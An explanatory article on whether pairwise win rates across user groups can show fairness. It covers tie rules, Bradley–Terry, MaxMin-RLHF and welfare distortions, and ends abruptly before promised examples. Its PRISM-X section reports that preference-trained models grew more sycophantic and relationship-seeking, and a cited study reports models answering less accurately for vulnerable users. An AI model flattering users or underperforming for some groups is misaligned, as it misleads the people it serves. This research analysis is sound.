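# What pairwise win rates can and cannot show about fairness across user groups

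## How a group win rate is produced and read

A pairwise win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which a judge prefers one AI model's answer to another's. Developers and researchers use it to evaluate language models because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade each answer on its own. They usually report a single figure for all users. Some now compute it separately for groups of users who share, for example, an age band, an ethnicity, a political party or a taste in answers, and treat the results as evidence about fairness. But a model that wins 60% of its comparisons in one group and 45% in another does not necessarily serve the second group worse. Reaching that conclusion takes several steps, and any of them can go wrong.

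### One comparison, from prompt to average

HUMAINE, a project at the research-recruitment company Prolific, uses human raters for this procedure. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and sorted them into 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant saw two anonymous models side by side and picked a topic. Every message went to both models at once, so the user's side of the two conversations was identical. After at least three turns, the participant compared the models on four specific qualities and then overall, choosing a winner or a tie each time. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which reuses the HUMAINE votes, each stored vote contains the two models, the winner, and the rater's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation.

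Other evaluations replace the human judge with a language model. *alpaca eval*, the documentation for the AlpacaEval automated evaluation package, describes the usual routine. The tested model and a fixed reference model, also called the baseline, answer the same instructions, and an automatic evaluator picks the output it prefers. The software shuffles the order of the two answers, since a judge may favour whichever comes first, and then averages the preferences over all instructions. Cost is one reason to automate. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an earlier simulation framework, reports that human annotation cost $242 for each evaluation of a single model on its 805 test instructions.

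To calculate a group's win rate, the analyst counts how many of the group's comparisons the tested model won against the reference model, then divides by the group's total number of comparisons.

### The definition

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the win rate a formal definition, and it needs only a label for the group to serve here. Write g for the group, M for the model under test and R for the reference model. Then:

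W(g, M, R) = the average of P_g(y beats y₀ | x), over prompts x from D_g, answers y from M and answers y₀ from R

D_g is the collection of prompts for group g, and P_g is the probability that the group's judge picks y over y₀ as a reply to x. The win rate therefore depends on five things: the group, the prompts, the tested model, the reference model and the judge. It is meant to evaluate only the tested model, but it can also rise because someone chose a weaker reference model or a more lenient judge. The group gap is W for one group minus W for another, with M and R held fixed, but the prompts and the judge often vary. HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, so two of its groups may differ in what they asked as well as in what they liked.

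Zhang and Ranganath also prove that a win rate is the only score that meets two conditions, up to a strictly increasing rescaling of the win probabilities. First, for a single prompt and a single pair of answers, the score must go up when the probability of winning goes up. Second, each prompt and answer must count in proportion to how often it occurs. This is a good reason to prefer win rates to other statistics built from the same comparisons, but it is not evidence that a win rate tracks benefit, meaning how much better off a group's members are with the model, because neither condition involves benefit.

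The permitted rescaling can also change whether two groups appear equal. Suppose the model wins 70% of the time on every prompt in one group, while in another it wins 50% of the time on half the prompts and 90% on the rest. Both groups have a win rate of 70%. But if we average the log-odds of winning instead, which the theorem equally allows, the first group scores 0.85 and the second 1.10.

Analysts estimate W from a finite sample. The estimate supports claims only about the distribution of pairs that the sample represents, as Li (2026) notes for a related statistic in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*.

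### Three ways to count a tie

The formula above has no ties in it, and real judges produce plenty. Take 100 comparisons with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses.

| Rule | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half credit for a tie | (50 + 10) / 100 | 60% |
| Ties dropped | 50 / 80 | 62.5% |
| Ties counted as non-wins | 50 / 100 | 50% |

All three rules are in current use. Petrova and colleagues award half a point per tie, as does *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of language-model judges. AlpacaEval gives half credit when the two outputs are exactly the same. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, disregard ties and divide wins by wins plus losses. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, a public leaderboard, also excludes ties. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) counts a tie as a win for neither side. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses a mixed rule.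 The judge sees each pair in both orders, the evaluators discard inconsistent verdicts, and ties stay in the denominator as non-wins. When ties count as non-wins, a 50% win rate no longer means the two models are even. In the example, the reference model would score 30%, so the tested model is well ahead at 50%.

For a single population, the choice of rule for counting ties is mostly a matter of labelling. Between groups, it can create a gap because some groups tie more often than others. Petrova and colleagues found ties in 9.7% of comparisons among people aged 18 to 34 and in 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. If a model won 60% of the decisive comparisons in both age groups, the gap between their win rates would be zero with ties dropped, 0.3 points with ties counted as half a win, and 1.7 points with ties counted as non-wins. The gap would arise only because the older group tied more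 often. The distortion grows when tie rates are further apart, as they are between questions. HUMAINE participants tied on 10% of overall verdicts but on 65% of verdicts about trust, ethics and safety. If a model won 60% of the decisive votes on both questions, its win rates would be 59% and 53.5% with ties counted as half a win, and 54% and 21% with ties counted as non-wins.

Giving each model half credit for a tie assumes that the two are equally good, and *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether that is what a tie means. The study used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply. Roughly 30–40% of the votes were draws. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates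 for draws improved the predictions by a relative 1–3%, even though draws were still among the results being predicted. Draws were also 37% more likely than usual on the questions that GPT-4.1 rated easiest, and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how likely a draw was. These effects are modest, but they mean that people who ask easier questions will tend to tie more, and half credit will then pull their group's win rate towards 50% whatever they think of the model.

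Some ties come from the judge rather than the question. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* treats a model judge's tie as informative when people don't settle on a better answer either, but as hiding a real difference when they do. The number of ties also depends heavily on how the judge is asked. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that scoring each answer separately left 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied, while asking for a direct choice on the same pairs left 3.9%. Anyone publishing group win rates could remove most of this ambiguity by giving wins, ties and losses for every group, so that readers can count ties however they like.

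### The Bradley–Terry model

With many models in play, analysts often condense the comparisons into one number per model. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each AI model a strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B)))

Equal strengths give a win rate of 50%. Zhang and Ranganath use an example to show how much the assumption lets us infer. If A beats B 60% of the time, A's strength exceeds B's by 0.41. If B beats C 70% of the time, B's strength exceeds C's by 0.85. A's strength therefore exceeds C's by about 1.25, and the formula predicts that A beats C 77.8% of the time, even though no one has compared them. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding ten to every strength leaves each predicted win rate unchanged.

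The original model does not allow for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, and it sets out older extensions that model ties directly. In one from 1967, a tie occurs when the difference in the two competitors' performance falls below a threshold. HUMAINE's published scores come from another such extension, with an adjustment to each model's strength for each demographic group.

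Bradley–Terry is also built into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that made preference comparisons so common in AI. Developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model that gives each answer a Bradley–Terry strength, and then train the language model to write answers with high reward.

### Two readings of fairness

When reading a table of group win rates, researchers tend to look at either the group gap or the worst-group win rate, which is the lowest among the groups compared. A small gap suggests that the model treats groups alike, and a high worst-group win rate suggests that it serves no group poorly.

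The gap between groups and the worst group's win rate can rank models differently. A model that wins 40% of comparisons in every group has no gap, but every group prefers the reference model. A model that wins 80% in one group and 60% in the other has a 20-point gap but a much higher worst-group win rate. *APPA* (2026), which proposes a training method for groups with different preferences, reports both kinds of measure, though for alignment scores rather than win rates. On one set of survey questions answered in eight countries, untrained base models scored about 0.94 on an evenness index, close to the best trained models' score of about 1.00. But the base models' lowest country score was 0.66 to 0.72, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 after training.

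A group win rate measures how often a group prefers a model to some opponent, and a group gap compares that rate between two groups. People read both numbers as measures of benefit, but neither shows how much a group gains. To support a claim about fairness with them, we need to know when preference counts follow benefit closely enough.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to train for worst-group fairness, also reports its success in group win rates. It addresses a defect in ordinary RLHF, where a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons averages the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error for a group, which grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. The experiments show the same effect of group size.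 With two equally large groups, the shared reward model ordered answers correctly 66.8% of the time for one and 70.4% for the other. At a ratio of ten to one, accuracy rose to 71.6% for the large group and fell to 42% for the small one, which is worse than guessing.

Their remedy has two stages. An algorithm first sorts users into groups and fits a separate reward model to each, alternating between the two tasks until the group assignments stop changing. Training then adjusts the language model at every step to favour whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. The idea comes from egalitarian theories of social choice.

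To test it, the researchers defined groups with clashing tastes through instructions to GPT-4, which acted as a simulated rater, a language model told to judge as a particular person or group member would. In the P3 dataset, one group (P3A) wanted answers that were "friendly, witty, funny, and humorous, like a close friend", and the other (P3B) wanted unfriendly ones. The instructions and the 50 test prompts both came from Jang and colleagues, who had written the instructions for their own work on personalised models. The reference model was the base Tulu2-7B, the open language model from which all the trained versions started. The researchers compared MaxMin with models trained with one shared reward model on different mixes of the two groups.

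| Training | P3A, friendly (%) | P3B, unfriendly (%) | Group gap (points) | Worst-group win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.78 | 55.56 | 2.22 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 mix | 55.85 | 52.62 | 3.23 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 mix | 55.56 | 48.89 | 6.67 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 mix | 58.06 | 46.67 | 11.39 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 mix | 56.00 | 45.00 | 11.00 | 45.00 |

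MaxMin has the smallest gap and the highest worst-group win rate, and it loses almost nothing among the friendly raters, whose win rates barely change from row to row. It also has the highest worst-group win rate on the other two datasets, but not always the smallest gap. Where the groups disagreed about how much detail an answer should have, the gap was 0.27 points for the 1:1 mix and 1.50 for MaxMin. Simulated raters who wanted answers fit for a PhD student preferred the MaxMin model to the base model in 60.00% of comparisons, and preferred the model from the 10:1 mix to the base model in 45.08%. For raters who wanted full background information, the figures were 56.00% and 45.98%.

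The 10:1 model's 45% win rate does not establish that it left the unfriendly group worse off than no training, because Chakraborty and colleagues do not state how they counted ties. If ties counted as non-wins, the model could have won more comparisons than it lost. The reported figures give a partial clue. Fifty comparisons scored in whole or half points can only yield whole percentages, so 57.78% must have come from some other count. It equals 26 wins in 45 decisive comparisons, which would fit dropping ties, as Jang and colleagues did. But neither figure for the 1:1 mix matches any number of wins out of 50 or fewer, so the actual procedure remains unclear. On a test of this size, MaxMin's gap of 2.22 points may also reflect a single comparison, and all of these results depend on how faithfully GPT-4 performs its assigned role.

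Researchers can try to improve results for the worst-off group without measuring win rates. Also in 2024, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues pursued the same goal without a separate reward model in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Their method adds the group's identity to the prompt and gives more weight during training to groups on which the model has accumulated larger losses. They tested it on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's most popular answer as the winner and a random alternative as the loser. For the worst-off country, they reported the training loss and the share of pairs the model ordered correctly, rather than a win rate against a reference model. Both measures improved. The researchers caution that the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that gains for the worst group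 often reduce performance on average or for the best group.

### What SharedRep-RLHF found

MaxMin is weakest for the small minorities it was meant to protect. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) reran one of MaxMin's early experiments, in which a majority of raters like positive film reviews and a minority like concise ones. They gradually shrank the minority and found that the two groups came near parity only when its share was at least about 20%. MaxMin learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone, so a group with few comparisons gets a poor reward model, and training then optimizes for a bad estimate of what the group wants. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a common set of preference features from everyone's data, and learns only the weights on those features separately for each group.

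Mukherjee and colleagues still report win rates for the minority, but they use the minority's true reward function instead of a judge. They know this function because they designed it. An answer wins if it scores higher on the function than the reference model's answer. The reference model is also much harder to beat, because it is a "gold" model trained directly on those true rewards. Win rates of 20% to 30% are therefore respectable here, and comparing them with Chakraborty and colleagues' 55% doesn't show which method is fairer.

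One test used school mathematics problems and a minority that mostly wanted to be led by guiding questions. At a minority share of 5%, the new method won 25.32% of comparisons and MaxMin won 4.93%. At 15%, MaxMin won 30.52% and the new method 24.92%, and at 20%, MaxMin won 31.65% and the new method 22.76%. So the new method helps when the minority is very small but can hurt when it is larger.

When the minority's share in the film-review experiment rose from 10% to 20%, MaxMin's average score on the minority's own reward function rose from 0.65 to 0.67, but its win rate for the minority fell from 28.31% to 23.97%. By the reward score, which is the experiment's closest measure of benefit, the group was slightly better off even though the model won less often.

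## What a win counts and what it leaves out

In the film-review experiment, a group's reward went up while its win rate went down. Even so, the proof by Zhang and Ranganath rules out most of the statistics that researchers might use instead of win rates.

### The best case for win rates

The proof rules out all scores except those that rise with the probability of winning and count each prompt and answer as often as it occurs. If a score didn't rise with the probability of winning, a model could score well even if it always produced the answer that the judge rejects. A score that ignored how often prompts and answers occur could give too much weight to answers that the model hardly ever writes.

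Ranking accuracy, the share of stored pairs that a model puts in the right order, fails the second condition because the model might almost never produce the stored answers. Ramesh and colleagues used this measure for their worst-off country. Average reward meets the conditions only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, and then it is a win rate on the log-odds scale, shifted by a constant. So an analyst who has only comparisons has no better-grounded statistic than the win rate.

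The proof takes the prompts and the reference model as given. Zhang and Ranganath call them "user-specified", meaning that whoever runs the evaluation chooses them, and a different choice gives a different, equally well-grounded win rate. The second condition also weights prompts and answers but not people. The proof uses one fixed function for the judge's probability of choosing each answer. A second group would have its own function, and neither condition implies that a 60% win rate is worth as much to one group as to the other. The group gap and the worst-group win rate both depend on win rates being comparable across groups, so the proof doesn't support them.

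### Direction without size

A win shows which answer someone preferred, but not by how much. Suppose a developer replaces the reference model with a new one for two groups of 100 users each, and every user reliably picks whichever model serves them better.

| Group | Members who gain | Members who lose | Win rate of the new model | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 60, by 1 unit each | 40, by 5 units each | 60% | −1.4 |
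| H | 40, by 5 units each | 60, by 0.5 units each | 40% | +1.7 |

Group G gains 60 units and loses 200, for a net loss of 140. Group H gains 200 and loses 30, for a net gain of 170. But G's win rate is 20 points higher than H's, so a developer who follows the worst-group win rate would work on improving the model for H.

If there are no ties and everyone chooses reliably, a win rate above 50% means the median member is better off. That is useful to know, but someone worried about fairness probably cares more about the 40 people in G who each lost five units.

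Adding up gains and losses across people assumes that a unit of gain or loss means the same for each of them, which is contested. The example does not depend on that assumption. If group G's 100 members were instead 100 prompts from one person, and the new model were slightly better for her on 60 and much worse on 40, she would be worse off by her own standards even though the new model wins 60% of the time.

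Counting votes prevents people from gaining influence by exaggerating how much they care. This is a good reason to settle disputes by voting, but it doesn't make the vote share a measure of benefit.

### An impossibility theorem for one person's preferences

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a theorem about the single-person version of this problem. Ordinal data show only which of two answers is better, and the theorem states that no training algorithm using only such data, however much of it, can always find the most preferred model among those available.

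The proof needs two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two sets of preferences can agree on this but weight the prompts differently, so that one favours model 1 overall and the other favours model 2. Both sets produce the same comparison data, so the algorithm must return the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

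Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. On one prompt, the first model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units. The second model makes improvements worth 0.2 units on each of the other two prompts, so it wins two of the three comparisons.

The theorem concerns a single set of preferences, which Whitfill and Slocum interpret as the developer's. They say they are not combining preferences across people, so the theorem doesn't directly address fairness between groups. But the same problem arises for each member of a group, along with the further problem of weighing members against each other.

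An impossibility theorem also shows only that a method must sometimes fail. To find out how often, Whitfill and Slocum showed experienced labelers two models that differed on just three prompts. The labelers picked the better answer to each prompt, said how much they would pay for the improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, a method trained on the choices alone favoured the preferred model 83.3% of the time, and a method trained on the amounts did so 90.3% of the time. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the one trained on choices was right 33.3% of the time and the one trained on amounts 91.7%. These add up to more than 100% because either model counted as right when a labeler had no preference.

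Whitfill and Slocum also collected more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgments from five labelers, on answers from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Stating an amount took the labelers about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. In one comparison, one answer was a full explanation of common data structures and the other was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the improvement was worth 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative, and the improvement was worth 0.13. A win rate counts each as one win, although the first improvement was worth nearly 50 times as much.

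The difference also shows up in trained models. Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model on the choices and another on the amounts, then tested both on comparisons they had held back. The two models produced the preferred answer almost equally often in the unweighted results, at 51.1% and 51.6%, but the figures were 52.8% and 56.7% when each comparison counted in proportion to the stated amount. The model trained on choices did better where the answers differed in style, and the one trained on amounts did better where they differed in substance.

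These amounts can't simply replace wins in a comparison between groups, because the labelers never paid anything and five people can't represent many groups. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put the labelers on a common scale. This is reasonable for training a single model, but it removes any difference in how much people care overall, so the adjusted amounts wouldn't show whether one group had far more at stake than another.

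### Equal win rates, unequal welfare

Once a group has more than one member, a single prompt with two possible answers is enough to cause trouble. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what comparison data reveal about a population's welfare, which they define as the average of its members' utilities. Write u(A) and u(B) for the utility that one person gets from A and from B, and F for the curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability of choosing A. Then:

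win rate of A over B = the average of F(u(A) − u(B)) over people

welfare gain from A = the average of u(A) − u(B) over people

Two populations can have the same win rate but different welfare gains unless F, the function that converts utility differences into win probabilities, is a straight line. The S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve is steep where people are nearly indifferent and almost flat where their preferences are strong, so a strong preference adds less to the win rate, relative to its size, than a weak one.

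In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) construct a population in which two models, A and B, have equal win rates but provide different average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how reliably people choose the option with the higher utility. One person in five gets a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B. The other four get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. When β is 5, the minority picks A 99.3% of the time and the majority picks A 37.8% of the time, so A's overall win rate is 50%, the same as if nobody could tell the models apart. But A provides an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for B.

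Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage with a ratio called distortion. It divides the best average utility that anyone could have achieved by the average utility of the option actually chosen, in the worst case. If each person supplies one comparison, no method of choosing can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. For β = 5 this is about 2.5. Unlimited data do not help, because more people only add more comparisons of the same kind. The standard RLHF approach of fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone does worse, with a distortion of at least roughly β when β is large. Chatbot Arena ranks models in the same way, so the model at the top of its leaderboard could in principle provide several times less average utility than one ranked below it.

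The same analysis also shows what a win rate does guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove an inequality that links A's win rate over B to the average utilities U(A) and U(B):

win rate − 1/2 ≤ β × (U(A) / 4 − k × U(B)), where k = (1 / (1 + e^−β) − 1/2) / β

If A wins at least half the time, the left side is zero or more, so U(A) must be at least 4k times U(B). For β = 1, A provides at least 92% of B's average utility. For β = 5 the minimum is 39%, and for β = 10 it is 20%. The guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably because a perfectly reliable chooser votes for A whether it is slightly better or vastly better. Someone who makes mistakes will make fewer of them when the difference between the options is larger, so their votes carry some information about how strongly they prefer one. All of these bounds assume that the Bradley–Terry curve describes each person correctly and that β is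 the same for everyone.

Averages can also hide inequality inside a group. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that gives weight to equality would rank the first answer higher. With one comparison per person, an analyst can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is split evenly into strongly opposed camps, because both produce a win rate of 50%.

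Evaluators can recover some of the information that a win leaves out. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preference types in a population. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also reveal this mix, and the time someone takes to choose may indicate how strongly they feel. Evaluators who already collect several votes from each person could therefore learn more just by recording which votes came from the same rater.

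### Do choice frequencies reveal intensity?

A defender of win rates can answer that they already imply how large a difference is. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a difference in strength of 0.41 and a 90% win rate to a difference of 2.20, so an analyst can calculate the difference from the win rate.

Gölz and colleagues note that if one person judged the same pairs many times and followed the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted strengths would recover that person's utilities, apart from an unknown constant added to all of them. But preference datasets typically contain one judgment per pair of answers, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, and one judgment can't show how often the person would prefer one answer to the other. A fitted reward model compensates by using judgments on similar prompts and answers, which requires assuming that preferences about them are also similarly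 strong.

When a choice is easy, frequencies also stop measuring how much better the chosen response is. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would estimate the two improvements to be about equally large.

Whitfill and Slocum's statistical evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is less convincing. They argue that if the model held, the stated amounts would follow a logistic distribution, but they bunch more tightly around the centre and have thinner tails. However, Bradley–Terry specifies the random error in a choice between two given answers, not how improvements should be spread across thousands of different pairs. Whitfill and Slocum also report that a model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared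 error than a model trained on choices. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had learned from amounts.

The bigger difficulty for groups is that win frequencies mix how strongly members prefer a response with how much they disagree with each other. In one group, every member might lean slightly towards A and pick it 60% of the time. In another, 60% of members might always pick A and the rest always pick B. Bradley–Terry assigns the same 0.41 difference in strength to both, although the first group has a mild shared preference and the second has a large dissatisfied minority. The defence therefore works for repeated choices by one person, but group win rates are almost never made up of such choices.

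### Hand's paradox

So far, each person has compared both models. Some evaluations instead give each user one model and ask for a score. An analyst can turn the scores into a win rate by drawing a random user of A and a random user of B and checking who gave the higher score. This win rate can favor one model even when most users would prefer the other if they compared both. Statisticians call this reversal Hand's paradox, after Hand's 1992 paper *On Comparing Two Treatments*.

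Three equally common types of user are enough to produce it.

| User | Score for A | Score for B | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | B |

If we compare the two scores from each user, A wins with two users out of three, or 67%. If we instead draw one of A's scores (2, 4 or 0) and, separately, one of B's (1, 3 or 5), A is ahead in three of the nine equally likely combinations (2 against 1, 4 against 1, and 4 against 3). Changing only how the scores are paired lowers A's win rate to 33%.

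The side-by-side figure measures how many people prefer A. The separate figure measures how often a random user of A gives a higher score than a random user of B. Neither measures average benefit. The average score is 2 for A and 3 for B, however the analyst pairs the users.

Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020), in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, discuss the paradox in response to a paper that had confused the two figures. That paper described a weight-loss drug trial in which a random treated patient ended up heavier than a random untreated one 48.6% of the time, and concluded that the drug had made 48.6% of patients worse off. But the average treated patient was one pound lighter. If the drug had taken exactly one pound off everyone, it would have harmed nobody, and the separate comparison would still have been close to even, because people's weights differ by far more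 than a pound. Greenland and colleagues also show that the two methods can conflict even on ordinary data. When both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the methods can point in opposite directions whenever the separate figure is between 17% and 83%.

*Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, points out that researchers usually reconcile the methods by assuming a constant effect. Even under that assumption, the methods agree only on which model is better. Suppose a new model raises everyone's score by exactly one point in two groups, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in the first group and 10 in the second. The new model wins 100% of the time in both groups if we compare each user's scores under the two models, but if we compare scores from separate users, it wins 64% of the time in the first group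 and 53% in the second. The 11-point gap between the groups comes entirely from the wider spread of scores in the second group.

*Who's Winning?* (2026) explains that in most clinical trials each patient receives one treatment, so researchers generally can't estimate how many patients would do better on the other. Side-by-side evaluation has an advantage over these trials because a chatbot user can try both models on the same prompt within a minute. But analysts should not compare a side-by-side win rate for one group with a separate-user win rate for another.

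### What people rewarded in PRISM-X

Even an evaluation that measured the strength of every preference perfectly would still measure only preferences, and people can prefer answers that don't help them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on what people reward when they compare models. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated AI answers for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, the researchers brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to test models that had learned from those ratings.

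Each participant used four models without knowing which was which. The base model was a standard version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters. The pooled model was the same Llama after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the personalised model also learned a separate adjustment for each participant. The prompted model had no further training but received a written description of the participant with each request.

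Participants held four rounds of conversation: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial topic and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw four replies and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

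| Model | Chosen after first reply | Rating, compared with base | Weekly payment, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | — | — |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The rankings after the full conversation gave similar results. Compared with the base model, the odds of being a participant's top choice were 1.7 times as high for the personalised model and 1.6 times as high for the pooled model. Participants rated the personalised model slightly higher than the pooled one, by 1.46 points, but the two did not differ clearly in the rankings.

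This is good news for win rates. Counts of favourites, ratings and payments all put the models in the same order, so for these four models the lack of information about size did not change the overall result. There was more disagreement within individuals. When the researchers worked out each participant's favourite from the ratings, it matched the top-ranked model only 68.8% of the time. Ratings and payments agreed on the favourite 72.3% of the time. Behaviour, such as which model someone wrote to first or wrote to most, agreed with the stated preferences only about 30–39% of the time, when chance alone would give roughly 25%. (Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated raters, who recovered the overall order far better than individual choices.)

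One difference between the models was that the favoured ones wrote more. First replies averaged 355 characters for the personalised and pooled models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. With each additional 100 characters, the odds that a participant would choose a reply were 1.57 times as high. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, and the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. Length therefore explains part of the difference in win rates between these models. But a longer reply may be more useful, so the adjustment could remove some real benefit along with the bias.

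The favoured models were also more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed too readily and flattered the user. An automated grader scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Training on preferences raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking, where the model behaves like a friend rather than a tool, by 0.63. It also raised specificity, meaning concrete advice tailored to the user, by 0.46. Holding length and the other traits constant, Kirk and colleagues found that ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking.

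Multiplying these figures together gives a rough idea of what people rewarded in their ratings. The rise in specificity goes with about 2.2 rating points, the rise in sycophancy with about 1.1, and the rise in relationship-seeking with about 0.7. So people rewarded specificity, which plausibly helps them, more than flattery, but they rewarded both. These are associations, and a user who is enjoying a conversation may also draw more agreeable responses from the model.

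Kirk and colleagues did not test whether the preferred models left anyone better off. Participants made every judgment within a session that averaged 52 minutes. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophancy made people behave less considerately towards others and repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI produced emotional attachment. If groups differ in how much they enjoy flattery, a flattering model could win more often in one group without helping that group more.

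### Errors that users don't notice

Accuracy is a part of benefit that researchers can check without asking anyone what they prefer. A group could receive less accurate answers and still prefer the model as often as other groups do if its members don't notice the errors. There is evidence that some groups receive less accurate answers and that people miss errors, though it comes from separate studies.

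*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) examines whether a model's accuracy depends on who is asking. The researchers put a short biography of an imagined or real user before multiple-choice questions and varied the person's education, command of English and country of origin. They used 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, so each answer was either right or wrong. They concluded that the models' failures fell disproportionately on vulnerable users. The three models, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, are now well out of date, and a biography pasted above an exam question is a crude stand-in for a real user. Still, the method can show whether a model that answers a question correctly for one person fails to do so for another, which a win rate can't show.

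Participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), an interview study of ChatGPT users, mostly said they could tell when an answer was wrong, especially if they already knew the subject. One recalled spotting mistakes on topics they were "already researching". This suggests that the people who most need an accurate answer are often the least able to penalise a wrong one. This evidence is self-reported, and people can't report the errors they missed.

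A confident or conversational tone makes errors harder to catch. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined answers containing expressions of certainty and found that people relied on them 65% of the time on average across the languages tested. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, the researchers estimated a nearly 10% chance of someone relying on a wrong but confident answer. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". These findings concern reliance and trust rather than preference, but a judge who believes a wrong answer has little reason to vote against it.

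None of these studies measured accuracy and preference for the same groups, so it remains unproven that a real group has received worse answers without liking them less. A win rate would also miss the problem if the reference model were equally inaccurate for that group, since both sides of the comparison would contain the errors. Researchers could easily measure both accuracy and preference by including questions with known answers among the prompts, letting members of each group ask them in their own words, and recording which model each person preferred and which was right.

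## How the reference model shapes the gap between groups

Win rates depend on the reference model, which can make comparisons between groups misleading because the reference model may suit one group better than another. This dependence matters little when comparing models within a single population, because they are all compared against the same reference model.

### Where a group gap comes from

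Write s_G(M) for the strength that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to model M in group G, and s_G(R) for the strength of the reference model in that group. The log-odds of a win rate W are ln(W / (1 − W)), and the Bradley–Terry formula makes them equal to a difference in strength:

log-odds of W(G, M, R) = s_G(M) − s_G(R)

The same holds for group H. Subtracting H's equation from G's gives the group gap on the log-odds scale:

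log-odds gap = [s_G(M) − s_H(M)] − [s_G(R) − s_H(R)]

The first bracket is how much more the tested model is worth to G than to H, which is what someone checking for fairness wants to know. The second bracket is the same quantity for the reference model. The votes determine only the difference between the brackets, so a gap between the groups can come from either model, even if strength measures benefit perfectly and both groups choose equally consistently. The examples below assume both conditions.

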